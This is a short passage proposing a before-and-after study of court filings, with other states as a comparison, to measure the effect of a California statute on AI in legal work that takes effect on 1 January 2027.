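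California's new statute on AI in legal work takes effect on 1 January 2027, so researchers could measure this by checking random samples of court filings from before and after that date. They would face the same difficulty as Budzyń and colleagues, because AI models and lawyers' habits will also change. Comparing California with states that have no such statute would help separate the statute's effect from those changes.
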